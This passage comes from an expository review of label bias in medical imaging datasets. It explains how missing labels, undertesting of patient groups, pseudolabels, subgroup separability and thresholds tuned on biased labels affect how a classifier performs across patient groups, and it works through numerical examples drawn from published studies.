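Dropping the unlabeled cases reduces group B from 10% to 5.8% of the training set. The remaining labels are correct, but the model has fewer examples of how the disease looks in group B. Collecting ten times as many patients would solve much of this problem by adding thousands of correctly labeled patients from group B.

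Counting the unlabeled cases as negative keeps group B at 10% of the training set. However, it labels 100 of the 200 sick patients in group B as healthy, compared with 180 of 1,800 in group A. This is label bias because a sick patient has a 50% chance of a wrong label in group B and a 10% chance in group A. Adding ten times as many patients labeled the same way would not change either percentage.

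In practice, coverage often depends on disease, because doctors write more about sick patients and test them more. Suppose the sources cover 150 of group B's 200 sick patients and 350 of its 800 healthy ones. Counting the uncovered patients as negative mislabels only the 50 who are sick. Dropping all the uncovered patients leaves a group B in which 30% of patients are sick instead of 20%, so the model may overestimate how common the disease is in that group.

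### Wording that the rules do not match

A rule-based report labeler recognizes only the phrases on its list. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli et al., 2023) cites an earlier observation that text-mining tools handle the phrase "no change from previous" badly. A radiologist may write this about a patient whose pneumonia is already on record. The tool finds no disease term in the report and outputs "No Finding".

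This failure would mostly affect patients who have many X-rays. Patients have from 1 to 89 images each in CheXpert and from 1 to 184 in the NIH collection. More than half of the patients with disease have over five images, compared with fewer than a quarter of those without disease.

Weng and colleagues tested for such errors by training and testing classifiers on one image per patient. The classifiers did considerably better when the researchers chose an image with a positive disease label, where the patient had one, than when they chose an image at random. They interpret this as evidence that many "No Finding" labels are wrong. The result is suggestive, but correct labels could also produce it. Choosing positive images removes the scans that sick patients had before or after their illness, and those may be harder to classify than scans of people who were never sick.

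Omitting a finding from the report has the same effect as describing it in unfamiliar wording. For atelectasis, which most of the Boston reports do not mention, coverage is only about one quarter. Even research on subgroups counts unmentioned findings as negative. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) uses more than 365,000 MIMIC-CXR images and counts every case that is not positive as negative, including uncertain ones, in both training and evaluation.

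*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists were not disproportionately uncertain about any subgroup in CheXpert, and concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of bias. That conclusion is too broad, because a label can be uncertain only if the radiologist mentioned the finding. Subgroups with equal rates of uncertainty could still differ in how often reports omit a finding.

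### Patients whom nobody tested

Many medical labels come from laboratory tests instead of reports. Common definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rely on a blood culture, so a patient who never had one counts as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, write the recorded label as

ỹ = y · t,

where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and t is 1 if a clinician ordered the test. The recorded label is 0 for every untested patient.

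They use the term disparate censorship for any difference between groups in the overall testing rate, P₀(t) ≠ P₁(t). Undertesting means that clinicians test one group less at the same level of risk. With r for a patient's risk, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

∫ max(0, P₀(t|r) − P₁(t|r)) dr > 0.

Equal overall testing rates can hide undertesting. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients in group A are at high risk, and clinicians test 90% of them and 20% of the others. That makes 180 + 160 = 340 tests. In group B, 600 of 1,000 patients are at high risk, and clinicians test 50% of them and 10% of the others, which makes 300 + 40 = 340 tests. Clinicians test 34% of each group, but they test group B less at both levels of risk.

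Undertesting creates false negatives only when some of the untested patients are sick, and even then it does not always make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other. Chang and colleagues prove that the model ranks patients equally well in both groups if the groups have the same features and the same relation between features and disease, because it then cannot distinguish the groups and underestimates risk in both alike.

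They also simulated groups that differed in risk. The simulated clinicians tested patients whose risk score passed a threshold, plus a few others at random. When the researchers raised the threshold for the high-risk group only, the gap in AUROC between the groups grew. When they raised it for the low-risk group only, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when the clinicians missed nearly all of that group's sick patients. Most sick patients were in the other group, so most of the positive labels remained.

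The second result offers limited reassurance because a model could rank patients within an undertested group well and still score most of the sick ones below the decision threshold, which AUROC would not show. The theory also assumes that tests are perfectly accurate and that clinicians follow sharp testing thresholds, which they don't do exactly.

In the Boston hospital's MIMIC-IV records, Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients and found that Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison did not adjust for differences in age or illness.

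Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, made that adjustment for emergency visits at the same hospital and at one in Michigan. They paired each Black patient with a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency), and left out visits without a match. In Boston the results were:

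| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count, before matching | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| Complete blood count, after matching | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Blood culture, after matching | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a marker of heart damage), after matching | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Matching reduced the gap in blood count testing from 9.1 to 1.7 percentage points, so age, sex, complaint and urgency explained most of the raw gap. The remaining gaps are small but similar at both hospitals, and the gap for troponin is reversed. If doctors ordered blood cultures regardless of how sick patients were, the gap in blood cultures would lead to about 8% fewer positive labels for Black patients at equal risk. The loss is probably smaller in practice, since doctors tend to test the sickest patients first. The study measured only testing and did not train a model.

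In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) list labels distorted by undertesting among the recurrent failures of health data research. They argue that reviewers should ask whether a label is adequate before applying any measure of fairness.

### Which treatment of untested patients works better?

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, compared two ways of handling untested patients, using simulated patients whose true condition they knew. In the simulation, clinicians tested a quarter of the patients. One group had half the disease rate of the other but was twice as likely to be tested. Over many simulated disease patterns, the median AUROC was 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients and 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as negative.

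Training only on tested patients was less dependable than its median suggests, because its AUROC fell to 0.623 for the disease pattern on which it performed worst. If clinicians test only patients with obvious symptoms, the training data contain no patients without them, and the model's predictions for those patients are guesses.

Chang and Wiens therefore propose a method that keeps the untested patients but does not assume that they are healthy:

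1. Train a model on the tested patients.
2. Train a second model to estimate how likely clinicians were to test each patient, given the patient's features and group.
3. Give each untested patient the first model's predicted probability of disease as a pseudolabel.
4. Retrain the first model on everyone, with a penalty that lowers an untested patient's predicted risk. The penalty is stronger for patients whom clinicians were more likely to test.
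5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

The penalty offsets the advantage of the group that clinicians test more often, whose recorded disease rate is closer to the true rate. The method had a median AUROC of 0.787 and a worst case of 0.768. Chang and Wiens also measured the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. This area is zero when the model performs identically for both groups. In the worst case, it was 0.060 for their method and 0.083 for the model trained only on tested patients.

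They repeated the comparison on 5,301 intensive-care patients, with sepsis as the outcome. Since about 90% of these patients had had a blood culture, the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true and hid some according to simulated testing policies. Their method reached a median AUROC of 0.620 and beat a model trained only on tested patients. Even the model trained on all the recorded outcomes reached only 0.633, so this task does little to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

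### Pseudolabels that a model is confident about

Some self-training methods keep a pseudolabel only if the model's predicted probability passes a cut-off, so coverage depends on the model's own predictions. *Dual Cross-image Semantic Consistency with Self-aware Pseudo Labeling* (2025), a study of software that outlines structures in medical images, describes two such methods, FixMatch and UDA, which use a fixed cut-off such as 0.95. According to the paper, a fixed cut-off discards much of the data early in training and doesn't account for some classes being harder to learn than others.

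The same problem can arise between groups of patients. If a model's confidence passes the cut-off on 70% of group A's images and 35% of group B's, each round of training adds twice as large a share of group A's images as of group B's. Lowering the cut-off would add more of group B's images but also more wrong labels. Even a high cut-off does not guarantee correct labels. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026) notes that these methods often assume, without checking, that a confident prediction is correct.

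Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, studied how wrong pseudolabels affect different groups. They define a benefit ratio for each group:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudolabels − accuracy without) / (accuracy with all true labels − accuracy without).

If a group's accuracy is 60% without pseudolabels, 75% with them and 80% with all true labels, the ratio is 15/20 = 0.75. A negative ratio means the pseudolabels made the model worse for that group.

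From upper limits on the model's error, they derive an approximation:

benefit ratio ≈ 1 − e / (√(2 ln(4/δ)/L) − √(2 ln(4/δ)/N)).

Here L is the group's number of truly labeled cases, N is its total number of cases, e is the share of all N labels that are wrong, and δ is the chance that the limits fail. Suppose two groups each have L = 100, N = 1,100 and δ = 0.05, which makes the denominator 0.207. If the starting model mislabels 10% of the first group's 1,000 unlabeled cases, e is 0.091 and the ratio is 0.56. If it mislabels 30% of the second group's, e is 0.273 and the ratio is −0.32, so pseudolabels help the first group and harm the second. These numbers are only indicative, because the formula compares limits on the errors, not the errors themselves.

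Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs and text, not medical data. In one experiment, a model classified online comments as toxic or not, and the subgroups were toxic and non-toxic comments that mentioned Asian, Black, Latin or White people.

| Training data | Lowest benefit ratio | Subgroups with a negative ratio (of 8) | Standard deviation across subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labeled comments, unbalanced | −13.8% | 3 | 19.3% |
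| 400, labeled comments balanced by subgroup | −11.3% | 2 | 17.3% |
| 400, labeled and unlabeled comments balanced | −7.4% | 1 | 15.3% |
| 800, labeled and unlabeled comments balanced | 3.9% | 0 | 7.6% |

Balancing helped a little, and doubling the number of true labels helped more, but results for individual subgroups varied widely. For non-toxic comments that mentioned White people, the ratio was 29.5%, 3.7%, −7.4% and 20.0% in successive rows of the table, so part of the pattern may be chance.

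### Does a group's share of the training data matter?

The harm from dropping uncovered cases depends on how much worse a model performs for a group when that group's share of the training data shrinks. Some shares are already small. In CheXpert, 78.2% of the data comes from White patients, 14.7% from Asian patients and 7.1% from Black patients, according to *From Detection to Mitigation*. Groups defined by both race and sex are smaller still. In the MIMIC-CXR data used by *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Asian men account for 1,231 of the 66,760 training images and two of the validation images.

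An influential early experiment found that models do worse on a sex that is underrepresented in their training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks on NIH images with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, keeping the number of images per disease the same for both sexes. Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. With a 25/75 split, average performance for the minority sex was significantly lower than with an equal split. An equal split worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. The main pattern also appeared in CheXpert.

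Later work found that balancing the training data by sex often fails to close the gap. Weng and colleagues trained models on datasets with 0%, 50% and 100% women, using one image per patient. For pneumothorax in the NIH data, the models did better on men at every mix, including when all the training images showed women. In CheXpert, the models did better on women. To test whether breast tissue caused the gap, the researchers cropped out the lower two fifths of each image, but the gap remained. A biological cause should produce similar gaps in both datasets, so they conclude that unknown features of each dataset are the main cause.

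Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, investigated why a group's share of the training data affects performance for some groups and not others. They pre-trained a model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it on datasets of constant size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, the model did equally well on old patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. Accuracy on one source of skin images was almost ten points lower when the fine-tuning data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the pre-training data nor the model's initial performance on it predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share.

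Separability was a better predictor. This is how well a model can tell from the image which subgroup a patient belongs to. Alloula and colleagues measured it as the total variation distance between the groups' internal representations in the model, among patients with the same diagnosis. The distance is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they do not overlap. They prove that if it is at most ε, then for two models fine-tuned on different mixes,

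|difference in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|.

The limit is loose, because a group's accuracy could still differ by 11 points with ε = 0.05 and overall accuracies one point apart. Stronger evidence comes from the tested datasets, where separability and sensitivity to share were correlated.

They then fine-tuned two large models that other teams had pre-trained on over a million images each. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by camera view or type of procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points. These results may not apply to models trained from scratch, for which Alloula and colleagues found effects up to ten times as strong. This may partly explain why Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained their whole network, found a clearer effect of sex.

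Evidence on age is weaker. Rafferty and Rajan found that in three datasets, a classifier did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were also less common in the training data. They did not vary each age group's share of the training data, so other differences between the groups, including the less reliable labels of older patients, could explain the pattern.

Rebalancing also does not correct wrong labels. In the invented dataset, a developer who counted uncovered cases as negative could sample group B nine times as often to match group A. The training set would then contain 1,800 sick cases from group B, but 900 of them would be labeled healthy, the same 50% error rate as before.

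## How a model takes up the label errors of one group

In the invented dataset above, half of group B's sick patients are labeled healthy. A model trained on those labels may miss most of group B's sick patients, miss hardly any of them, or miss extra sick patients in both groups alike. The outcome depends on whether the model can recognize group B from the image, how large group B is, and whether the labels used to set the decision threshold contain the same errors.

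### The mixture formula

Training pushes a classifier's output toward P(y|x), the probability that a patient with image x has a positive label y. Every patient belongs to some group a, so this probability is a sum over the groups:

P(y|x) = Σₐ P(y, a|x)

By the definition of conditional probability, each term equals P(y|x,a) · P(a|x), which gives

P(y|x) = Σₐ P(y|x,a) · P(a|x).

The first factor is how often patients of group a with this image get a positive label. The second, P(a|x), is the probability that such an image comes from group a, and it measures separability. If the image identifies the group, P(a|x) is 1 for that group and 0 for the others. If the image carries no information about the group, P(a|x) is the group's share of the data, as Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*.

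Suppose that in both group A and group B, 90% of patients with a certain kind of image have pneumonia. Group A's labels are correct, but half of group B's sick patients have a negative label, so only 45% of group B's patients with such an image have a positive label. The decision threshold is 0.5.

| What the model can tell from a group B image | P(B\|x) | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is certainly from group B | 1 | 0.45 | No |
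| The patient is probably from group B | 0.6 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Nothing, and group B is 10% of the data | 0.1 | 0.855 | Yes |
| Nothing, and group B is 95% of the data | 0.95 | 0.4725 | No |

In the third row, the correct labels from group A outweigh the errors, so the model doesn't miss group B's patients. In the last row, the errors outweigh the correct labels, and the model misses patients in both groups because it gives both the same score.

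If the model recognizes the group, wrong labels have the same effect as a stricter threshold. Suppose that a random share m of the group's sick patients are labeled negative, and let p be the score that correct labels would have produced for a patient. The model's score is then (1 − m) · p, so with a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the patient only if p is at least 0.5 / (1 − m). This minimum is 0.67 when m is 25% and 1 when m is 50%. At moderate error rates, the model therefore still finds the obvious cases but misses less obvious ones.

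Multiplying all of a group's scores by the same positive number does not change their order, so the loss does not affect the group's own AUROC. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows more generally that developers can optimize AUROC without knowing how many labels are wrong, as long as the chance of an error depends only on the true class. To optimize measures such as F1, they need to know the error rates.

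### Testing the formula on eleven pairs of datasets and groups

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this reasoning on chest X-rays and photographs of the skin and the back of the eye. They matched each dataset with the patient attributes recorded in it, giving eleven pairs. For each pair, they trained a classifier to predict the patient's group from the image and used its AUROC as the measure of separability.

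| Dataset | Images | Groups compared | Separability (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Eye | Men, women | 0.642 |
| HAM10000 | Skin | Men, women | 0.723 |
| HAM10000 | Skin | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.803 |
| PAPILA | Eye | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.812 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | Lighter, darker skin | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.920 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.930 |
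| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | White, non-White | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | White, non-White | 0.951 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | Men, women | 0.980 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | Men, women | 0.986 |

Jones and colleagues then relabeled 25% of the sick patients in the second group of each pair as healthy. For each pair, they trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, and tested all twenty on unaltered labels. Where separability was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabeled group fell more as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy for men also fell significantly. They suspect that the classifiers had learned separate rules for men and women, which left fewer images for learning each rule.

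These results fit the formula, but they do not show that separability is the cause. All six pairs above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below are skin or eye images, so some other property of chest X-rays could explain the difference. The eye dataset was also the smallest, and real losses are harder to detect in small datasets.

Jones and colleagues also tested how much information about a patient's group the trained disease classifiers contained. They froze each classifier except for its last layer, which they retrained to predict the group. Among models trained on altered labels, the more information the images contained about the group, the more the model contained too. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant association of this kind. Wrong labels therefore seem to lead a model to learn which group a patient belongs to.

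Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, found the same effect in software that outlines faces in photographs. They shrank the training outlines for some of the women but none of the men. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 0% to 100%, a measure of the distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups rose from 0.10 to 0.29.

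A model can contain group information for harmless reasons, so finding it does not show that the model learned biased labels. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, a simple classifier could predict demographic attributes from the internal representations of a chest X-ray model that had not been trained to predict them. The group information could come from biased labels, but also from real differences between groups in anatomy or disease rates.

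### Harm that shows no gap

When the model cannot distinguish the groups, label errors in one group can harm both groups equally. Suppose that group B makes up 40% of the data, that disease is equally common in both groups, and that half of group B's sick patients are labeled negative. Then 20% of all sick patients have the wrong label, so the model gives each image a score of 0.8p, where p is the true probability of disease given the image. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses sick patients whose p lies between 0.5 and 0.625. Sensitivity is the same in both groups, so an audit that only compares groups does not detect the harm. Jones and colleagues conclude that comparisons between groups may not detect label bias when separability is low. To detect the harm, an auditor has to compare sensitivity with what a model trained on correct labels would achieve.

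This problem is less likely with chest X-rays, since every group that Jones and colleagues tested was easy to recognize. Label bias against one of these groups should usually produce a visible gap, as long as the auditor scores the model against correct labels.

A small mislabeled group does better when the model cannot recognize it, so developers might try to remove group information from the model. Jones and Glocker prove that this cannot improve performance if the evaluation data follow the same distribution as the training data. It can help only when the group information is misleading in training and the evaluation data are free of that bias, as when a model trained on biased labels is tested on correct ones.

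Even then, the gains may not appear in practice. When Parikh and colleagues shrank half of the women's outlines, standard training left a gap of 5.5 percentage points between men and women in how well the predicted outlines overlapped the correct ones. They then tried three methods that make the model's internal representations of the two groups alike. One left the gap at 5.5 points, and the others widened it to 6.3 and 6.7.

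### Group size and the mammogram experiment

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) distinguished the effect of separability from that of the dataset by changing one while holding the other fixed. They trained a network on 192,090 mammograms from Emory University's EMBED collection to classify breast density. Radiologists grade density from A (mostly fatty tissue) to D (mostly dense tissue), and the network had to distinguish C and D from A and B.

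The researchers grouped the images by the manufacturer of the mammography machine: Hologic (89.0% of images), GE (8.3%) and Fujifilm (2.7%). A classifier identified the manufacturer with an AUROC of 1.00. For comparison, the researchers also divided the same images at random into three equal groups, which the classifier could not tell apart (AUROC 0.50). In one group at a time, they relabeled all images from 30% of the patients with density C as not dense.

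They set the decision threshold at the score that gave a 10% false positive rate over the whole validation set, which is data that developers hold back from training and use to tune the model. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that contained the same errors as the training labels. The table gives the sensitivity for the mislabeled group, measured against correct labels in both cases.

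| Mislabeled group | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three random groups | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

With correct validation labels, sensitivity barely fell in the random group but fell by 13 to 17 points in the two small recognizable groups. The images and the type of error were the same in each case, so this is better evidence for the role of separability than the comparison across datasets.

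The false positive rate for Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, which is consistent with the stricter threshold that the formula predicts for a recognizable group. The single threshold came mostly from Hologic images, and the scores of Fujifilm's dense images no longer reached it.

When Hologic was the mislabeled group, the threshold was set on its own images, so it fell along with their scores and sensitivity barely changed. Part of the harm fell on GE images, whose labels were correct. Their false positive rate rose from 17.0% to 22.8% because the threshold was now too low for them.

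### Thresholds set on biased labels

Hologic's sensitivity was 0.898 when the validation labels were correct and 0.518 when they were wrong. The training data were the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the threshold.

For example, suppose a validation set has 1,000 dense and 1,000 non-dense Hologic images. About 90% of Hologic's dense images have density C, so if 30% of those are mislabeled as non-dense, the group labeled non-dense grows by about 270 images to 1,270. If the model flags 92% of the dense images and 10% of the truly non-dense ones, it flags about 248 of the mislabeled images and 100 of the others, so its false positive rate appears to be 27% instead of 10%.

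To bring the apparent rate down to 10%, the developers must raise the threshold until the model flags only 127 of the 1,270. Even if all 127 were mislabeled dense images, the model would flag only 47% of the 270. The mislabeled images look like any other images of density C, so the model must also miss more than half of the density C images that have correct labels. The observed sensitivity of 0.518 is slightly above 47% because images of density D, none of which were mislabeled, are easier to recognize as dense. The true false positive rate for Hologic images fell to 1.2%, though the developers would believe they had set it at 10%.

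Biased validation labels also harmed all groups about equally. When one of the random groups was mislabeled, sensitivity fell from about 0.915 to 0.826, 0.828 and 0.826 in the three groups. The model missed roughly twice as many dense images in every group as before, but a comparison between groups would find a difference of only 0.002.

The damage depends on which measure the developers use to set the threshold. If the labels miss some sick patients at random but never mark a healthy patient as sick, every recorded positive is actually sick. Developers who aim for 90% sensitivity among the recorded positives will then get close to 90% among all sick patients. A target for the false positive rate is less reliable because the recorded negatives include the missed patients, who can distort the measured rate.

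A sensitivity target is unreliable when the labels miss mainly subtle cases, because the recorded positives are then easier to detect than the missed ones. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses this harder case, in which the recorded positives are an unrepresentative sample of all positives. In real chest X-ray models, a single threshold can be too strict for one group and too lenient for another, though researchers dispute whether labels are the cause.

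### What a small expert-labeled set can repair

The easiest repair is to have experts label a validation set and then reset the threshold. In the mammogram experiment, correct validation labels raised sensitivity by 38 points for Hologic, but only by 5 for GE and 2 for Fujifilm. A better overall threshold helps the group that dominates the validation set but does little for small groups, whose scores have shifted relative to everyone else's.

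A small expert-labeled set also contains few patients from small groups. If CheXpert's 200 validation studies have the same racial mix as the whole dataset, about 14 of them come from Black patients. Even with 200 healthy patients, an estimated false positive rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

*Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Tjandra and Wiens, 2023) presents a training method that accounts for label errors. It uses an alignment set, a small number of cases that have both the ordinary label and an expert's label. The two labels must differ in at least some of these cases. The method trains two networks together. One predicts the disease, and the other estimates the probability that a case's ordinary label is correct.

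1. Train both networks on the alignment set alone, where the answers are known.
2. Train the disease network on all the data. Each ordinary label counts in proportion to the estimated probability that it is correct.
3. Hold the disease network fixed and update the other network, so that it trusts labels that match the disease network's predictions. The alignment set stays in this step, because otherwise the second network could satisfy its objective by distrusting every label.
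4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 alone would reduce the influence of a group with many wrong labels, so Tjandra and Wiens divide the weights in each group by the group's estimated share of correct labels. If a group has 1,000 cases and an estimated 40% of its labels are wrong, its weights sum to about 600, and dividing them by 0.6 restores the sum to 1,000.

One test used 15,873 intensive-care stays from the Boston hospital's records to predict acute respiratory failure. Tjandra and Wiens scored each method by the harmonic mean of its AUROC and a measure that equals 1 when sensitivity and the false positive rate match between White and non-White patients at every threshold. Their method scored 0.84, and the next best scored 0.81. All the competing methods also had the expert labels, so the advantage comes from how their method uses them.

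They then varied the size and group balance of the alignment set. Performance dropped noticeably once the set fell to about 3% of the training data or less. The method tolerated imbalance as long as the smaller group made up 20% to 80% of the set, but results worsened outside that range.

Real datasets may need larger alignment sets than these figures suggest, because fewer of their labels may be wrong. In the experiments, 20% of the labels in the larger group and 40% in the smaller group were wrong. At those rates, an alignment set of 254 stays, or 2% of the respiratory failure training data, would contain about 66 wrong labels from which to learn the error pattern. If only 5% of labels were wrong, it would contain about 13.

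Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, study whether the same score means the same risk in every group. They prove that a model that meets this condition on biased labels will generally violate it on the true ones. Suppose group A's labels are correct, but half of group B's sick patients are labeled negative. A score of 0.45 that matches the recorded labels in both groups then means a true risk of 45% in group A and 90% in group B.

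Their correction adds a penalty during training and requires the label error rates for each group. When they estimated these rates from the data instead of using the true ones, the improvement in overall performance was limited. Of the methods they compared for choosing among trained models, selection on a validation set with correct labels gave the best accuracy and the smallest differences between groups.

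None of their eight datasets was medical. A small difference between groups did not always mean that a method predicted well. In one dataset, used to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam, the method with the smallest difference had an AUROC of 0.257, which is worse than chance.

If developers know which group has reliable labels, they may be able to use that group in place of experts. Parikh and colleagues gave their outlining network a separate adjustment for each group during training and then applied the reliable group's adjustment to everyone. In the mixture formula, this means the model uses the reliable group's P(y|x,a) for every patient. The method reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 when half of the women's outlines were shrunk, and from 21.0 to 8.9 when all of them were. It assumes that the same rule is right for both groups, and it fails if no group has reliable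 labels.

Developers can also use software to find suspicious labels for experts to check. Confident learning, a common technique, looks for cases where a model trained on other cases confidently disagrees with the recorded label. The standard version assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class, which rules out label bias between groups. *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) describes a version that searches for errors in each group separately. On a set of hate speech labels, it found more of the wrong labels than the standard version did.

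This kind of search works poorly when a group's errors are very common. When Parikh and colleagues shrank half of the women's outlines, confident learning estimated an error rate of 15.0% for women, compared with about 3% for men. When they shrank all of them, the signal weakened, because the model had learned the error and its predictions no longer differed from the labels.

### Are the injected errors realistic?

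Jones, Stanley, Tjandra and their colleagues all took existing labels, treated them as correct and then changed some of them. Their results therefore show how a model responds to the kinds of error they chose, and real label errors may be different. Researchers work this way because studying real errors requires a dataset with ordinary labels, expert labels and patients' group membership, and Li and colleagues note that these are rarely available together.

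Injected errors probably exaggerate the difference between groups. Jones and colleagues mislabeled a quarter of the sick patients in one group and none in the other, whereas real labelers make mistakes in every group. If the labels miss 20% of sick patients in group A and 30% in group B, and the model recognizes both groups, both face a stricter threshold. Patients need a p of 0.63 in group A and 0.71 in group B to be classified as sick, so the extra harm to group B is limited to its patients with p between those values.

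Errors injected at random, on the other hand, may be too mild, because radiologists and software are more likely to miss subtle disease than obvious disease. Suppose that half of a group's sick patients are subtle cases with a p of 0.7, and that 25% of all its sick patients are labeled negative. If the errors fall at random, a subtle case scores 0.525 and the model flags it. If the same number of errors fall entirely on subtle cases, half of those are labeled negative, so a subtle case scores 0.35 and the model misses it. Unlike random errors, these can also change the order of patients within a group and so lower its AUROC. Stanley and colleagues came closer to real errors by mislabeling only density C, which is easily confused with B.

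The labels treated as correct also contained errors, since those of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR came from report labelers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some of their datasets may already contain underdiagnosis, though they expect its effect to be smaller than that of the errors they added. Their experiments therefore measure the harm from adding errors to labels that already had an unknown number of them.

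Some studies use real labeling errors instead of injected ones. *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies* compared classifiers that label brain scans as normal or abnormal. The F1 score was 0.76 for the classifier trained on a non-specialist physician's labels and 0.90 for the one trained on a neuroradiologist's labels. The labeling errors made the model worse, but the comparison did not involve patient groups.

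*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) reports that models writing chest X-ray reports detect atelectasis and small one-sided effusions less often than other findings, and suggests that the models inherited noise from their training labels. The pattern persisted with a second model and a second labeler. But small effusions are also harder to see, so a model trained on perfect labels might miss them too.

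In a collection of skin lesion outlines drawn by several people, Parikh and colleagues estimated an error rate of 27.2% for patients with darker skin and 13.9% for patients with lighter skin, before altering any labels. They could not tell how much of this came from the annotators and how much from lesions that were harder to outline.

The closest real test used breast MRI scans that each had both an expert's tumor outline and a machine-made one. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) found that training on the machine-made outlines widened the accuracy gap between age groups by 66%.

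## What an overall accuracy figure can and cannot guarantee

Developers often summarize a medical model with one number, such as 93% accuracy or an AUROC of 0.90 over all test patients. Anyone who takes that number as evidence that the model is safe for every patient group relies on four premises:

1. The test patients resemble the patients on whom hospitals will use the model.
2. The reference labels are correct.
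3. The model makes errors about equally often in every group.
4. Every error costs the same.

If all four are true, each group's accuracy equals the overall accuracy. Any of them can be false while overall accuracy stays high.

### Test patients and reference labels

If a model is right for 95% of patients in group A and 75% in group B, and group A makes up 90% of the test patients, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%. At a hospital where group B makes up 40% of patients, its accuracy would be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 75% = 87%. Test data should therefore match the patients on whom hospitals will use the model, as Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) point out in *Machine learning for medical imaging*. Researchers more often test on a random part of the data they collected for training, which has the same mix of patients as the training set.

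A device can also change its own test set by discarding images it rates as low quality, which may be the difficult ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns about this in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), and recommends also calculating the result as if the model had failed on every discarded image. If a device discards 100 of 1,000 images and is right on 93% of the other 900, it has classified 837 images correctly, so its accuracy on all 1,000 is 83.7%.

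Accuracy measures agreement with the reference labels, whether or not they are true. If 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, a model that always recognizes the patient's true condition scores 95%, while a model that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%. Petersen and colleagues note that testers cannot detect systematic errors that the training and test labels share. Random errors, by contrast, make a model look worse in the group with the noisier labels, even if it is equally good for everyone. Santomartino and colleagues found that labeling tools' error rates differ by age, so a model's apparent accuracy may differ by age for this reason alone.

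### How far one group can fall behind

Overall accuracy is the sum of each group's accuracy multiplied by its share of the patients. It therefore sets a lower limit on the accuracy in any one group. In the worst case, all the errors fall in that group, so with overall accuracy A and a group share s,

group accuracy ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / s.

For an overall accuracy of 93%, the limits are:

| Group's share of test patients | Lowest possible accuracy in the group |
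|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 7% or less | 0% |

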